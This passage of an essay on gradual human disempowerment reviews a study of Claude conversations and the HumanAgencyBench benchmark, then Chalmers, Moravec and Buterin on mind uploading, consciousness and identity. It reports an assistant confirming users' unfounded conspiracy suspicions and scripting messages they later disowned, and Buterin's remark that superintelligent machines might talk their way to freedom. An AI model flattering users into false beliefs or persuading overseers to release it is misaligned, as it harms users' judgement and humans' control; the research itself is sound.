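AI companies' figures show that people already delegate a great deal to AI, but they don't measure what people lose by it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Sharma and colleagues report that software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations in Anthropic's data on its Claude assistant from December 2025. A programmer who asks Claude to find a typing error counts toward that share as much as one who lets it design a whole program.

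Sharma and colleagues used the same data to study how often conversations might harm users by leading them to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. One Claude model screened 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week and discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model then rated the rest for each risk, from none to severe.

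Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

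In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to someone they were attracted to, and Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. In another, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted later told it, "it wasn't me". Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back to tell it.

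The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that period, but the study could not establish why. People who submit ratings are not typical users, and they may have changed during the year or become more willing to confide in an AI. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They even gave high ratings when they had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

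In the study, the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a loose test because there were only four levels. A rating of "moderate" would pass whether the human had chosen "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The results also come from one company's assistant, and other assistants may behave differently.

A low rate of harm in these conversations would not show that people were keeping their influence over society, because Sharma and colleagues count even a prisoner as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. But they suggest a way these harms could contribute to a wider loss of influence. Before AI systems replace workers entirely, people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If those who work with AI let it make their value judgements, more and more important work may come to reflect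 values that nobody chose.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 AI models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that they think support human agency. One AI model wrote the requests and another graded each answer by deducting points from ten. In one request, a statistics student wanted help working out why a measure kept falling as she added variables to her model, but didn't want to be told the answer. One version of Claude asked her questions and suggested an experiment, and scored ten, while an older version explained the answer and scored zero.

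| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask a question when a request omits crucial information | 24.2% |
| Decline to act as a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Help a student think instead of giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Leave an important life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Correct a false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| Respect a user's unusual values | 42.1% |

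No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's were the most likely to leave important decisions to users, scoring 59.5 per cent against 17.8 per cent for xAI's, but they did worst at respecting unusual values, such as a user's strong preference for palindromes over money. More capable models sometimes did worse. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, whereas the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. However, the newest models in the test asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are a better guide to how much assistants can vary than to how they behave today.

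People disagree about what supports agency. A lonely man might think an assistant respects his choices more by agreeing to be his companion than by refusing. When the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers, each person's scores agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The AI grader's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The tests also consist of single messages in English, so they cannot detect dependence that develops over months. Sharma and colleagues did not follow individual users from one conversation to the next either. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, with and without the AI's help, to find out whether delegation makes people worse at deciding.

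### Whether AI advisers would help people resist

If AI systems did what people asked, people could ask them whether humanity was losing control and how to prevent it. If the systems were good advisers, they might notice the danger before any human economist did, explain it to voters and draft the necessary laws. People would then be better equipped to defend their influence than any earlier generation.

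Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat many such efforts, because those who resist replacing people will lose out to those who do not. For example, the owner of a delivery company might ask her AI adviser whether to replace her human managers. It tells her truthfully that if every company does this, people will lose much of their influence over the economy. It also tells her that her rivals have already done it and charge 10% less than she does, and that she will go bankrupt if she keeps her managers. Her bankruptcy would not prevent the wider loss, so she replaces them. A general whose enemy lets machines choose targets in seconds might receive similar advice. Everyone who follows this honest advice contributes to an outcome that none of them wants.

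Advice to individuals would therefore not be enough, but people might still act together. The 1833 law bound competing textile mills, so an owner who obeyed it did not have to fear that a British rival would undercut him by employing younger children. AI advisers might make such rules easier to negotiate and enforce. But people would need a legislature that still answered to them, which is why *Position* urges governments to tax AI while they still have an incentive to care about citizens. Agreements between countries would be harder, because no legislature has authority over them all and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

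The market might also favour AI advisers that flatter people over ones that warn them. If users prefer conversations that put their judgement at risk, as the ratings of Claude suggest, companies have a reason to offer flattering advisers, though they do not have to. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies to test a model that scores possible answers during training. Selecting answers by its scores did not much change how often disempowering replies appeared. That is better than amplifying users' preference for such replies, but it would not produce an adviser that reliably resisted it.

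Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates might help by representing people's interests faithfully while remaining competitive. For example, a delegate could bargain with a company's AI over a tenant's rent and get her a better deal than she could get alone. Her wishes would then affect the outcome, but she would have to trust the delegate in any negotiation too fast or complicated for her to follow. She could do the bargaining herself only if she could think as fast as the AIs.

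## The argument that humans must be uploaded to remain AI's equals

In 2010 David Chalmers argued that people could keep up with superintelligent AI only by becoming superintelligent themselves, and that they would probably have to give up their biological brains to do it. He reached this conclusion by considering what place humans could have in a world with such systems and ruling out the alternatives.

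### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers listed four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He judged them by what would be good for the humans concerned, so he dismissed extinction as obviously undesirable.

In isolation, humans and AI systems would have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lived in its own virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Isolation also lasts only as long as the stronger side allows it. Japan's rulers restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded an end to the restrictions.

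Inferiority means that humans would share a world with AI systems as their inferiors. Chalmers worried that this would diminish human lives. He also thought it might be unworkable, because the AI systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. He thought it might be more attractive if the AI systems valued human happiness above everything else, but he still much preferred to be their peer. Some people who build AI have resigned themselves to inferiority. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He did not want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

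The remaining option was integration, in which people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains, or by emulating their brains and then enhancing the emulations. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) says that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" in the long run. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Because his claim is about the long run, enhanced biological brains might still keep up for a period.

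### From Moravec to Buterin

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had proposed something similar in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to outgrow humanity as children outgrow their parents, and asked whether people could share in the machines' future. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because even improved humans would still be made of proteins and slow nerve cells, which would make them second-rate robots. He imagined instead a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a machine body. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's heirs and was not trying to stop them from taking over. He saw uploading as a way for people to join them if they wanted to.

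Elon Musk gave the idea a more defensive purpose. In 2016 he warned that even under a benign AI, people might fall so far behind that they became its house cats, and he co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. He argues that the main thing holding people back is the slow connection between brain and computer, since they can express their thoughts only as fast as they can speak or type. Musk therefore assumes that a biological brain can keep up if its connection is good enough, which is a more modest assumption than Chalmers's.

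*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) presents interfaces and uploading as successive steps. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, welcomes radical new technology but thinks people need to choose its direction deliberately. When he asked people which future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Banks's Culture. He found that the Minds were completely in charge there too, and concluded that humans could hardly be more than pets in a world dominated by friendly superintelligence.

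Buterin also considers the reverse arrangement, in which superintelligent machines take orders from ordinary humans, as the ships' computers do in *Star Trek*. He thinks it could not last, because civilisations that let AI decide would outperform those in which humans insisted on control, and the machines might also talk their way to freedom. If you were the legal slave of an eight-year-old, he suspects you could, given enough time to talk, persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free. Having many rival superintelligences would not help either, because people could still be pets even if none of the rivals ever defeated the others.

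Buterin would begin with tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. But he expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and that no group of people using tools by hand could compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces would therefore come next, cutting each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading. He admits that the later stages "get weird", but thinks something like this is the most natural path to a future in which "human beings are not just pets".

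In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a choice between AI superintelligence and human superintelligence. He said he could be totally wrong about the route, and that people should probably explore ten routes at once. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was not sure that living as an AI's pet would be so bad. Wiblin had enjoyed his childhood, when he did not understand what the adults around him were doing, and thought he might enjoy living that way again. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and pointed to people with more than ten million dollars who keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are just more visible than those who prefer a quiet life. Even if he is right, the minority who want power over their future would still have reason to look for a way to keep it.

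Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a post in which Buterin calls for "choosing a positive direction" over undifferentiated acceleration. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom. It also discusses why learning and thinking for yourself may matter more as AI improves. These habits would protect the exercise of agency but would not close a thousandfold gap in speed, so if Buterin's 2023 diagnosis is correct, people would need something more.

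### The argument in five premises

Chalmers, Moravec, Musk and Buterin differ in their aims and how far they would go, and none of them defends every step of the following argument. But it shows how the fear of becoming AI's pets leads people to propose uploading.

1. Only AI's equals will keep their agency.
2. Only enhanced minds can be AI's equals.
3. Enhancement on that scale requires uploading.
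4. A person survives being uploaded.
5. Uploads would hold real power.
6. Therefore humans can remain agents, but only by being uploaded.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that people must upload to remain agents, and premises 4 and 5 are needed to show that uploading would be enough. If the first three were true but premise 4 or 5 were false, people would lose their agency whether or not they uploaded. The next sections discuss premises 4 and 5, that a person would survive uploading and that uploads would hold power. Premises 1 to 3 concern ability and whether agency depends on it.

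### Whether ordinary minds could keep up

By definition, no ordinary person could equal a superintelligence alone, but a group might do better. Thousands of people at a company can design an airliner that none of them could design alone, because they divide the work. But they have to talk to each other, and talking is slow. During a ten-minute meeting, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have the equivalent of almost a week to think and to consult other AI systems that are just as fast.

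AI advisers and delegates could help people get what they want, but would not make people equal to AIs, because the AIs would be doing the thinking.

It therefore seems that only enhanced minds could equal a superintelligence, if one exists. People could avoid the problem by never building one, but Buterin doubts that they could hold off forever without a world government powerful enough to find and stop every small group with suitable computers. He told 80,000 Hours that delay only gives people more time, and that they need to decide what to use it for. One possible use is to become superintelligent themselves.

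### Whether a living brain could be fast enough

Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip goes through billions of cycles. The comparison is crude, because a brain does many things at once and one firing is not equivalent to one cycle. But people cannot speed up nerve cells as engineers have sped up chips. Drugs, training or changes to genes might help someone learn faster or remember more, but nobody knows how to make living tissue think a thousand times faster.

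A brain-computer interface would not remove this limit. Suppose a woman has a task that takes her ten hours, and an implant lets her pass nine-tenths of the thinking to a computer, whose share takes practically no time. She still needs an hour for her own tenth, so she finishes only ten times faster. To finish a thousand times faster, she would have to cut her own share to 36 seconds. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that if a fraction *b* of a task still runs at the old speed, the whole task can never run more than 1/*b* times faster. The connection that Buterin describes would save her the time she spends typing and reading, but it would not speed up her own thinking.

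This supports Chalmers's view that people who want to match AI's speed must eventually leave the biological brain behind. It supports uploading only in Chalmers's broad sense of the word, which includes replacing nerve cells one at a time with artificial ones. The case is also weaker for abilities other than speed. To match an AI's knowledge, a person does not need to store it all in her head if she can look it up.

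The woman with the implant would not necessarily lose control either. In 36 seconds she could approve or reject the computer's plan, as a company director approves plans that took her staff months. If she understood the plan and could enforce her decision, she would have the final say while doing a thousandth of the thinking. The calculation shows that she could not match the computer's speed, but this matters to her agency only if agency requires equality.

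### What speed and copying would provide

An upload running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would experience 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day.

| What happens outside | How long it lasts for the upload |
|---|---|
| A two-second pause in a conversation | About 33 minutes |
| A one-hour meeting | About six weeks |
| Eight hours of a biological human's sleep | About eleven months |
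| One day | About 2.7 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |

On a powerful enough computer, an uploaded lawyer could receive a contract in the evening and study it for what felt to her like most of a year before her biological opponent woke up. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, though, and the first emulations might well run more slowly than biological brains.

Speed would also help less with work that depends on the physical world. An uploaded biologist could not make bacteria grow faster, so waiting overnight for them would take nearly a year of her own time, though she could do mathematics or write software in the meantime.

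Besides running faster, uploads could be copied. A hospital could train one uploaded surgeon and then run a hundred copies of her, each with her skills and control of a surgical robot. The copies would also share the gaps in her knowledge. If she did not know how to treat a rare complication, neither would they, at least until one of them worked it out and told the others.

Speeding up a human mind does not turn it into a mind designed for the task. Someone who needs ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper would need 0.6 seconds as an upload running a thousand times faster, while the chip in an ordinary phone does it in less than a millionth of a second. The upload could use a calculator, but so could a biological human. In other problems, each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations to check. A planner who checks them one by one can handle only about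 ten more choices at a thousand times the speed, because ten doublings multiply the combinations by 1,024. A better method could help her far more than the extra speed.

AI systems can also run on fast computers and copy themselves, so these abilities would give uploads an advantage over biological humans but not over AI. An upload might even be at a disadvantage on the same hardware, since it would have to use much of the computing power to simulate nerve cells. Uploads might use their extra time to redesign themselves, but they might not remain the same people if they did.

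Wiblin made a similar objection to Buterin's plan in the 80,000 Hours interview. Nobody who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build a machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. Wiblin expects a human mind would likewise be a burden to a machine that could think and improve itself without one. The same competition that pushes people to adopt AI would then lead them to remove the human part.

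Buterin replied that flying is easy to specify, while success in the world often depends on politics, deception and reading other people, which human minds evolved to handle. He added that AI already draws on human minds, because engineers train it on enormous amounts of text and video that people made. This shows that human minds contain something valuable, but if AI systems can learn what people know from those texts and videos, there is no need to keep a person inside the machine. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the person even if human minds are useful at first.

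Wiblin concluded that people would have to ban AI systems without a human component, which he thought would be very hard. But if people can enforce such a ban, they already have the final say over AI and do not need uploading to get it. If they cannot, uploads will have to compete with AI systems not designed around a human brain. A temporary ban might still be useful if people could not enforce it forever but could enforce it long enough to enhance themselves.

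### Whether agency requires equality

People with very different abilities can have equal rights and equal political power, so relations between humans do not fit the premise that only AI's equals will keep their agency. A tenant who reads badly can take a brilliant landlord to court and win. Democracies give a professor and someone who never finished school one vote each. Chalmers's "inferiority" could therefore mean either that people would be less able than AI systems or that they would be subject to them. Among humans, the first does not imply the second, since a prime minister can dismiss scientific advisers who know more physics than she does.

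Buterin's child master also looks less helpless if other people can step in. In most legal systems, an eight-year-old cannot make a binding contract to give away valuable property, so a court would probably refuse to enforce the paper she signed. The law protects children this way because adults expect clever people to take advantage of them. But this protection depends on adults who understand the trick and can overrule the person who played it. Buterin's example has no such adults, and humanity would have none if every human were in the child's position.

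The law protects unequal humans partly because their inequality has limits. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person has enough strength to kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing without our permission. People might be in the same position under a dominant AI.

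The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful, and argues that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. AI systems that trade with one another might want courts and property rights for their own use, and might hesitate to rob humans if doing so made all other owners worry about their own property. Chalmers answered that a system much more powerful than people, with quite different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

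Even if Hanson is right, the law might protect people only as it protects an eight-year-old, whose inheritance is safe but who cannot vote. That protection would also last only as long as the AI systems found respecting it useful.

People do not have to match AI in ability if they can make and enforce rules that bind it. If they lose that power, matching it becomes important because they would have to be able to resist AI systems themselves. But ability alone would not make them secure, since even a brilliant upload could depend on a computer that somebody else could switch off.

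## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

A person would survive uploading only if the upload were conscious and were the same person as the original. Chalmers treats these requirements separately, because an upload might be fully conscious and still be someone new. Whether an upload could meet them may depend on how the uploading is done.

### Ways to upload a mind

In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain and record its nerve cells and their connections, layer by layer. They would then load the record into a computer model that simulates how the cells behave. The process would destroy the brain. Chalmers reports that many people think this may be the first uploading method to become feasible.

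Gradual uploading would replace the brain a little at a time, perhaps while the person is awake. In the best-known proposal, a tiny robot attaches itself to a single nerve cell, learns to imitate it, and takes over its job, possibly by exchanging radio signals with a computer. It then moves on to the next cell. By the end, no biological brain is left, but at no moment does a whole brain stop and a whole computer start.

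Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it working. It would probably need a scanner that could monitor individual cells and connections from outside the skull, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no such scanner was expected soon.

The scan and the upload's first experience might also be far apart in time. A clinic could preserve a brain at low temperature, and someone could upload it a century later. Chalmers also considers reconstruction, in which a superintelligent AI uses medical scans, videos, letters and friends' recollections to work out what a dead person's mind was like.

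### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Nobody has an instrument that detects this, and it is not obvious that we could tell from even a complete physical description of a mouse whether it feels anything. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how nerve cells do it either.

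His main argument asks what would happen to a person's experience during gradual uploading:

1. Each artificial part does exactly what the old part did, so the person behaves normally throughout.
2. Her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist.
3. It would not vanish suddenly.
4. It would not fade gradually.
5. Therefore it persists, and the finished upload is conscious.

To support the third step, Chalmers supposes that consciousness disappears when a surgeon replaces one particular part of the brain. The surgeon could instead replace that part in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, in which case the surgeon could divide that piece again. If it never fades, a person's entire inner life must eventually depend on one cell or something even smaller.

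The fourth step concerns a man whose experience has partly faded halfway through the process. He might see a sunset in black and white, but he would still call it red because his brain processes the signals as it always did. He would apparently also still believe that it looked red to him. Chalmers finds it implausible that a man who reasons perfectly well could be so wrong about his own experience.

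People do sometimes make this kind of mistake. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist they can see. They also walk into furniture and invent explanations for it, so their thinking is clearly impaired. The man at the sunset, however, has normal judgement, so a critic would have to explain how he could be so badly mistaken.

The first step assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a nerve cell does. Selmer Bringsjord argues that human minds can do things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers, replying to his critics in *The Singularity*, sees little reason to believe this. He adds that if brains rely on some natural process that computers cannot imitate, engineers might build the same process into an artificial system. That system might preserve the mind, but it would not be an upload running on an ordinary computer.

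Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would win over most doubters, because they would meet uploaded friends and relatives who seemed unchanged. He is probably right, but their seeming unchanged would not be evidence that they were conscious. The first step of the argument implies that they would behave the same way even if they felt nothing. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes a respondent who noticed a similar problem. An accurate emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic simply because it was accurate.

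### Why an upload might feel nothing

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him notes in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back replies that a native speaker could have written. The man still understands none of it, and Searle thought a computer running a program understands no more than he does. For the same reason, he thought a simulated mind would not think, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet.

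Searle later considered replacing a brain with silicon chips, and he rejected Chalmers's fourth step. In one of the outcomes he described, the patient slowly goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report that he sees a red object. This outcome is hard to make sense of because the chips process every signal just as the nerve cells did, so nothing in the patient's head corresponds to his new thought that he is going blind. Searle would have to say that the patient has this thought without his brain doing anything different.

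Chalmers also answers the storm comparison by pointing out that although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts work together. The comparison therefore does not settle whether a simulated brain is conscious, which depends on whether consciousness resembles wetness or computing in this respect.

In his best-known objection, Ned Block imagined the billion people of China using two-way radios to control an artificial body, each following a few simple rules and together reproducing the organisation of a human mind for an hour. Block doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything. Anyone who agrees must hold that organisation alone does not produce consciousness, and so must reject Chalmers's third or fourth step. A functionalist can answer that a brain would also seem unlikely to have experiences to anyone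 who saw only its cells, none of which understands anything.

Block also described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list. It might talk like a person, but its inner workings would be nothing like a person's. Chalmers's argument therefore applies to an upload that reproduces the brain's organisation, but gives much less support to one that engineers have simplified until it only behaves like the original.

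Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason for doubt. According to this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. An ordinary computer has the wrong physical structure, whatever program it runs, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on one would not be conscious. Supporters of the theory must reject Chalmers's fourth step, or possibly his third, because they think experience can disappear while behaviour stays the same.

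People can doubt that an upload would be conscious without believing that only living tissue can be. Chalmers treats two kinds of gradual uploading as equivalent: one replaces nerve cells with chips in the same places, and the other moves the cells' work to an outside computer. But if integrated information theory is correct, chips that affect one another physically as the nerve cells did might preserve experience, while the outside computer would end it. The patient would give the same answers either way, so asking her would not reveal which procedure was safe.

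Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, call mind uploading incoherent. They defend a view they name biological idealism, which holds that experience is fundamental and that matter is how experience appears from outside. On this view, a separate conscious subject exists only where a living system, such as a cell, continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. They argue that a computer can at most imitate a mind because its parts and goals come from elsewhere. They compare copying a brain's organisation to copying a map and expecting to get the land.

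If they are right, a person's experience must end at some stage of gradual uploading. They must therefore reject Chalmers's third or fourth step, or the first if they expect the artificial parts to stop behaving like the old ones. They say an experiment could refute their view's prediction about gradual replacement. An experiment could show that people stop behaving normally after a certain amount of replacement, but if people kept behaving normally, it could hardly show that they had stopped feeling.

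Much of their case depends on defining consciousness as the continuous process of being a living subject, which they think goes on even in dreamless sleep. If a machine had experiences without that process, they write, "we need a different word for it, not consciousness". But someone considering uploading wants to know whether she will see, hear and feel anything afterwards, and renaming her experiences would not make them less real to her. Their conclusion also requires accepting idealism. In a large 2020 survey of philosophers, only about 7 per cent leaned toward idealism about the external world.

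Chalmers's argument is more plausible than his opponents', at least for an upload that reproduces the brain in full detail, because they must accept that a person could keep thinking clearly while her judgements about her experience became completely detached from it. But this doesn't prove him right, and integrated information theory shows how he could be wrong.

### Arguments about identity

Even a conscious upload with the right memories might be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Preserving the organisation of a mind might therefore preserve consciousness without preserving the person.

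Philosophers disagree about what preserves a person. According to biological theories, a person lasts as long as her brain or body does, while according to psychological theories she lasts as long as her memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Robert Nozick argued in his closest-continuer theory that she is whichever later being most closely continues her, provided it does so closely enough.

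The main argument that uploading kills people starts with nondestructive uploading. Suppose a machine copies Dave's brain and leaves him unharmed, so that there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems obvious that BioDave is still Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave. So DigiDave would not be Dave after destructive uploading either, and Dave would be dead.

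A closest-continuer theorist can answer that destroying the brain matters because it leaves DigiDave as Dave's closest continuer. Some people find it unacceptable that Dave's survival should depend on what happens to another body. The view that both beings are Dave is even harder to defend, since it makes them the same person as each other even though one may be asleep while the other is reading.

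The main argument that people can survive uploading starts from gradual replacement. A surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for a hundred months. He seems to still be Dave after the first month, and no later month seems to turn him into somebody else. If he remains the same person through each month, he must still be Dave after the hundredth, when his brain is entirely artificial.

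This argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave gradually dies. Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, and then over minutes. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so to replace them one at a time within a day, the robots would have to replace about a million every second. That is only about 0.001 per cent of the brain, and Dave's stream of consciousness might never break. If the whole process took ten seconds, a tenth of his brain would change every second, and continuity would be much less certain. The limit of this series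 is instant replacement, and Chalmers finds it hard to see why survival should stop there, though he accepts that it might.

He thinks the best reply for a pessimist is that the intermediate stages carry a person's identity from the old brain to the new one. A ship may remain the same ship while carpenters replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Thomas Hobbes complicated the example by supposing that someone keeps all the old planks and reassembles them. A surgeon could likewise reassemble Dave's old nerve cells and produce a second claimant to being Dave, so gradual uploading avoids the problem of copies only if nobody saves the parts.

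### A copy and an original for one week

Suppose Ruth is dying. On Monday a hospital scans her brain without harming it and starts running her upload that afternoon. On Thursday she reconciles with her brother after years of silence, but the upload, which runs in another city, has no record of it. She dies the following Monday.

| View of identity | Who is Ruth during the week? | What happens when the patient dies? |
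|---|---|---|
| Biological | The patient | Ruth dies |
| Psychological, with a rule that a person cannot branch | Nobody | Nothing, because Ruth ended when the upload started |
| Closest continuer | Probably the patient | Ruth dies, or the upload becomes Ruth |
| Derek Parfit's | Perhaps neither, but both continue what matters | Most of what matters continues in the upload |

In the second row, a simple rule has a strange consequence. Ruth would cease to exist because a technician switched on a computer in another city, although nobody had touched her since the scan. A closest-continuer theorist who says that the upload becomes Ruth has a similar problem. The upload would be somebody else on Monday morning and Ruth by evening, although nothing about it had changed.

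The biological answer seems the most natural. If the patient lies awake on Sunday night, afraid of dying, it would be odd to tell her that she has nothing to fear because she is also in another city. She cannot expect to wake up there, since the upload has been awake all week.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that we are wrong to care so much about identity. He relied on cases of division, such as one in which surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body. If both halves work, neither resulting person can be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. But the person would have survived if only one half had worked, and it is hard to see why it would be worse for both to work. Parfit concluded that what matters is that a person's psychology continues, whether or not the person who has it is strictly the same one. He did not write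 about uploading, but he discussed a teletransporter that builds a replica on Mars and leaves the original with only a few days to live. He thought having the replica was about as good as ordinary survival.

A follower of Parfit could compare Ruth's death to taking a drug that erases her memory of the past week. The upload would have her childhood memories, her sense of humour and her half-finished book, but would still be angry with her brother. That is a loss, but a much smaller one than everything ending on Monday. If Ruth had lived for another twenty years after the scan, the loss would have been far greater, because she and the upload would have had time to become very different people.

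Supporters of uploading also disagree about what happens to the patient. As McKenzie and colleagues explain, some think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending either would be a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so it might sometimes be permissible to create and delete branches as long as the memories last. On the first view, the patient's death is as bad for her as any other death. On the second, the hospital could reduce the loss by copying her memories of the last week into the upload, including Thursday's visit from her brother.

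Ruth's case therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a scan would let her escape death, but less reason to think the scan would be worthless to her. Someone who shares Parfit's values might be glad of it, but someone who wants to wake up after the procedure should not count on doing so. The case that gradual uploading would preserve the person is stronger, because no second candidate exists during the process. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading would be a form of survival, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. People may have to decide whether to undergo destructive uploading before the safer, gradual method exists.

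### What philosophers and specialists believe

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report how academic philosophers answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" in 2020. Of the 1,016 who answered, 27 per cent accepted or leaned toward survival, 54 per cent toward death, and 19 per cent gave another response. The question does not specify whether the replacement is gradual or sudden, or whether the emulation is conscious. Some who answered "death" may have thought the emulation would feel nothing, and others that it would be a new person.

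When PhilPapers asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival. Like uploading, teletransportation replaces the original brain, but with another biological one. Opposition to uploading was greater, which suggests that some philosophers object to the computer as well as to the copying, although the two questions did not have exactly the same respondents.

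Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers cites an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, from 2009, that also asked about the teletransporter. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent death. Among those who held a biological view, 12 per cent favoured survival and 70 per cent death.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of the dead for possible revival, are more hopeful. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked them to imagine whole brain emulation "done optimally" as a way to revive themselves or someone they knew. Of 22 respondents, 16 at least leaned toward the view that this would be revival and allow continuity of experience, five leaned the other way, and one was unsure. The researchers had invited 46 people through professional networks and a biostasis conference,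 and they acknowledge that such people are likely to be optimistic and may have a financial interest in the field. The respondents were also considering someone who would otherwise stay dead, and emulation is easier to accept in that case than when it requires destroying a healthy brain.

Some people care about their upload in roughly the way Parfit recommended. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be two hundred years after destructive uploading as about the person they were that day. The survey write-up calls this baffling and asks whether those respondents would really treat a small risk to the simulated person as seriously as the same risk to themselves now.

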